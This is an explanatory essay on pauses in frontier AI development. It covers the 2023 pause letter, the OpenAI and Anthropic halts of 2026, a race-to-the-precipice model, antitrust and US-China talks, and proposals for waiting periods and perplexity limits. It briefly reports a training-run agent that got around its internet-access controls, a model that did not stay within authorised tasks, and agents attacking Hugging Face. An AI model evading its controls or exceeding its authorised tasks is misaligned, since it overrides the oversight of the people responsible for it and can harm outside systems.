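In March 2023 an open letter asked every AI developer to stop training its most powerful systems for six months, and no company publicly agreed. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its work and shelved a new model, and Anthropic postponed training its next one. These pauses count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, but the companies set the terms themselves, and outsiders could check very little.

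### The letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, published the letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" within weeks of GPT-4's release. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every major developer, and to be imposed by governments if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. Research on less powerful systems could continue.

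More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, but few of the signatories ran a laboratory that would have had to stop.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, did not see how a pause could work without governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about what needed to stop. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues thought it distracted from harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Others warned of an "overhang", in which chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so the first models trained afterwards would be a bigger jump in capability.

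The companies kept developing AI. Musk had registered his own AI company that same month. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and it released the first version in December. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter rather than making a concession. Competitors took about a year to release a model that clearly beat GPT-4, so someone who looked only at products might have thought the industry had paused.

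In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he says that studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but the 2023 letter calling for a pause also asked for audits and shared rules, which the companies could have started on that year.

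### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first halt followed the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. The largest run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August, six days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

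The second halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. It set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

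Employees had been pressing for a slower pace too. By late July, 1,134 people at AI companies had signed the public statement "Pacing the Frontier", nearly half of them from Anthropic. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have far more say over a training run than most people who signed in 2023. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they thought using their names could hurt their careers.

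Amodei, who had also signed, used the same phrase for his essay of 12 September. One reason he gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

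Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wanted to spend the extra time on better-run operations, alignment (making models behave as intended), research into what happens inside models, and testing.

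On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced that Anthropic had itself delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

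Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning of the latest models | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Public release | Pretraining of the next model |
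| What continued | Sales, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra | Work on less capable models | Sales of earlier models | Sales, and work on existing models |
| How long | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | No new date in the first reports | At least six weeks |
| Who could check | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anyone, for the release but not for internal use | Anthropic, and evaluators if it showed them its plans |
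| Cost | Not published | Some competitive ground, by OpenAI's account | Sales of the new model | Part of a lead of a few months |

Anthropic's delay is the hardest to assess. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and compute to train them further, as it would have done anyway.

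There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already said on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably rescheduled something. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors.

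It is less clear how much a developer loses by pausing. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. A longer delay attracted less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead.

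Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they saw the company's schedules before and after a change. OpenAI has matched Anthropic's commitment to let them in. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them an employee's full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

### How a close race reduces safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) why a company might skimp on safety even if it fears a disaster. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins.

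A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at $1-e$, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$. Doing so is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. It therefore cuts its safety to win whenever

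$$s-\Delta>(1-e)s,\quad\text{or}\quad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can prevent this by choosing a safety level no higher than $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.25 and complete enmity, it chooses 0.25 and accepts a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can double its safety level to 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.25, it can choose full safety, because the second team would rather let the leader win safely than take a bigger risk to win itself.

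More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Information also makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of $\mu/(ne)$, which is 0.5 with two teams, complete enmity and $\mu$ equal to 1. If both teams know each other's capability and their own, the winner's average safety is only 0.33, because a team that can see a competitor just behind it has a reason to choose a lower safety level.

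Judged by the model alone, OpenAI's decision to publish how well its AI models predict text, a measure it used to keep private, would seem to be a mistake, since the company admits that the figures give competitors a clearer view of its position. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Teams that make agreements need information about one another to check that each is keeping its word, as the United States needed to be able to detect Soviet tests.

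### A few months ahead of one rival, a year ahead of another

Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If full precautions would slow a company by 12 months, and "a few months" means three, then a three-month lead has a Δ of 0.25 in the model. The 12-month slowdown is invented, so the comparison between the rows matters more than the exact numbers.

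| Nearest rival | Lead | Safety with complete enmity | Safety with enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American company | 3 months | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A Chinese company | 6 months | 0.5 | 1 |
| A Chinese company | 12 months | 1 | 1 |

As long as American companies race each other, the leader has only three months to spend on safety, however far behind China is. If they agreed to move together, their nearest rival would be China, 6 to 12 months behind, and they could at least double that time without Beijing's cooperation. This is a good argument for Amodei's second step. It also suggests that politicians who cite China as the reason not to slow down often overlook the closer competition among American companies.

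Theft could destroy this advantage. If a Chinese company stole the weights of the best American AI system, the lead would be close to zero, and the model predicts that safety would be too. Anthropic's choice to use part of its delay to guard its weights therefore makes sense even if its only aim is to have more time later.

Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to reduce how far safety work sets a company back. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If attracting staff and customers made up for a quarter of the time lost to safety work, each month of lead would allow a third more of that work. Mowshowitz replies that by racing ahead, Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build powerful AI faster. Amodei accepts that being in front speeds up the field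 and that a company in second place can still set an example, though he thinks it would have less influence.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, explains why Anthropic might not stop alone. Suppose it believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60% if a competitor does. The chance of disaster is then 20% with Anthropic and 40% with a competitor, so stopping reduces the danger only if the chance that someone else goes ahead is below 50%. This is Glover's replacement argument again, but it applies to stopping for good and not to a six-week delay, after which Anthropic would still be developing AI.

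The model has a single finish line and counts only the winner's precautions, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any company had won. A company that keeps losing control of its agents also has reasons to pause that are unrelated to the race, including lawsuits and the loss of customers. OpenAI's August and September halts look more like pauses for those reasons. Anthropic's delay is closer to what the model describes, a leader giving up part of its lead.

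### The competitors who did not wait

Google released a stronger model in mid-November, after Anthropic had decided on its delay, so Anthropic's restraint evidently did not stop Google. The race argument also implies that a company which holds back will soon lose its position, but six weeks is too short to test that. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused even though, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, they have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

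NVIDIA has opposed Amodei's approach. It earns money from every company in the race, so it would lose sales if they all slowed down. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. He argued that developers should work in the open instead of in "a dark room". Openness lets more people find faults, but it would not have given OpenAI's staff more time to respond in July.

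American law also discourages companies from slowing down together. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and concern for safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts have good reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the largest American carmakers settled a government case accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. AI companies that claim to be slowing down for safety could likewise be agreeing to spend less on research.

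Amodei asks governments for limited exemptions so that companies can cooperate on safety. A law that gave every company the same waiting period would avoid most of the problem, because each would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its competitors. A company can also pause on its own without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

A more personal criticism is that Anthropic wants everyone to slow down now because it is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and does not want its chief executive to decide the pace. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raised a similar suspicion in June. Anthropic had just called for laboratories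 to slow down or pause, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

Both observations are fair, but a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule bad, and its design matters more. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would restrict the leader more than the companies behind it. A rule that held every large developer at its present speed would instead preserve the leader's position. In either case, the obvious answer to Karpf's question about who decides is legislators. Amodei largely agrees. He wants laws as well as voluntary commitments, and thinks states should be free to add stricter laws.

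### Talking to China

The United States and China have discussed AI for several years without agreeing to limit it. Presidents Biden and Xi promised talks in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful, but it didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted.

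After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident channel. If one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, an early warning might prevent a government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But neither the channel nor the dialogue requires either country to slow down AI development.

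An agreement to slow AI development would be much harder to verify than a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. A training run produces no explosion to detect, and inspectors in a data centre could learn commercial or military secrets. Amodei acknowledges that an authoritarian government might sign an agreement and secretly break it. He therefore wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it negotiates.

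In the race model, the effect of chip controls depends on how China reacts. The controls lengthen the American lead, which leaves more room for safety. But they may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep them behind permanently, which raises enmity. If lead and enmity both rise by half, safety stays where it was, and the American companies cannot safely use the added lead to slow down further.

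Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that China would not necessarily push the frontier forward on its own if American companies stopped. He would like Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but distrust of China is a stronger reason to think a pause infeasible than to think it undesirable. Amodei also expects great benefits from AI and believes that Anthropic can build it safely, and he promises to stop if he changes his mind. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident that he would notice in time if he were wrong.

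### A limit on speed and a limit on capability

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November has five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them as follows:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, not just before they sell it.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that were unsafe.
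- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Models would have to meet safety thresholds before a company could advance further.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. Its effect grows as AI research speeds up. Suppose a company takes six months to build each new model and then has to wait 90 days before that model can help with the next. It would produce about 1.3 generations a year instead of two. If AI cut the building time to one month, the wait would reduce the company's output from 12 generations a year to three. However fast building became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

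Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. This would still allow 26 generations a year, so it is mostly a way to find out whether such a rule works. During the two weeks, the company may use a new model for alignment and security research, but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research falls into which category. Evaluators with good access could check those decisions, although some research serves both purposes. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and the previous model can keep working on the successor in the meantime.

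OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

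OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just suggested a way to measure capability for this purpose. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that it has not seen in training. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, the log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

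$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower loss $L$ is better, and $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. Combining this with OpenAI's figures, including some reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, shows how small the changes have been.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
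|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a strong argument for stopping before that range to improve the monitoring. The unpredictability is also a weakness of the measure, because regulators can tell from the number that something new may appear, but not what it will be or how dangerous.

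A perplexity limit would not weaken as training methods became more efficient, which is one clear advantage over the thresholds in American and European law, which count computing operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for the same reason.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. Companies use different test data, so they cannot yet compare their scores directly. Perplexity also does not capture improvements made after pretraining. For example, teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and keep making its models more powerful by other means. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity,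 and regulators would need them.

The two proposals would work best together, because a waiting period slows a rapid series of improvements but sets no limit on how powerful a model can become, while a capability limit doesn't slow a company down until the company reaches it. Amodei's fifth principle already resembles OpenAI's thresholds. Both companies would allow AI to become much more powerful as long as safety kept up. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders reject that approach and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

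Someone also has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them, and says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another for its own use. Amodei would let officials block a model before it does harm, but in 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken a similar power in SB 1047.
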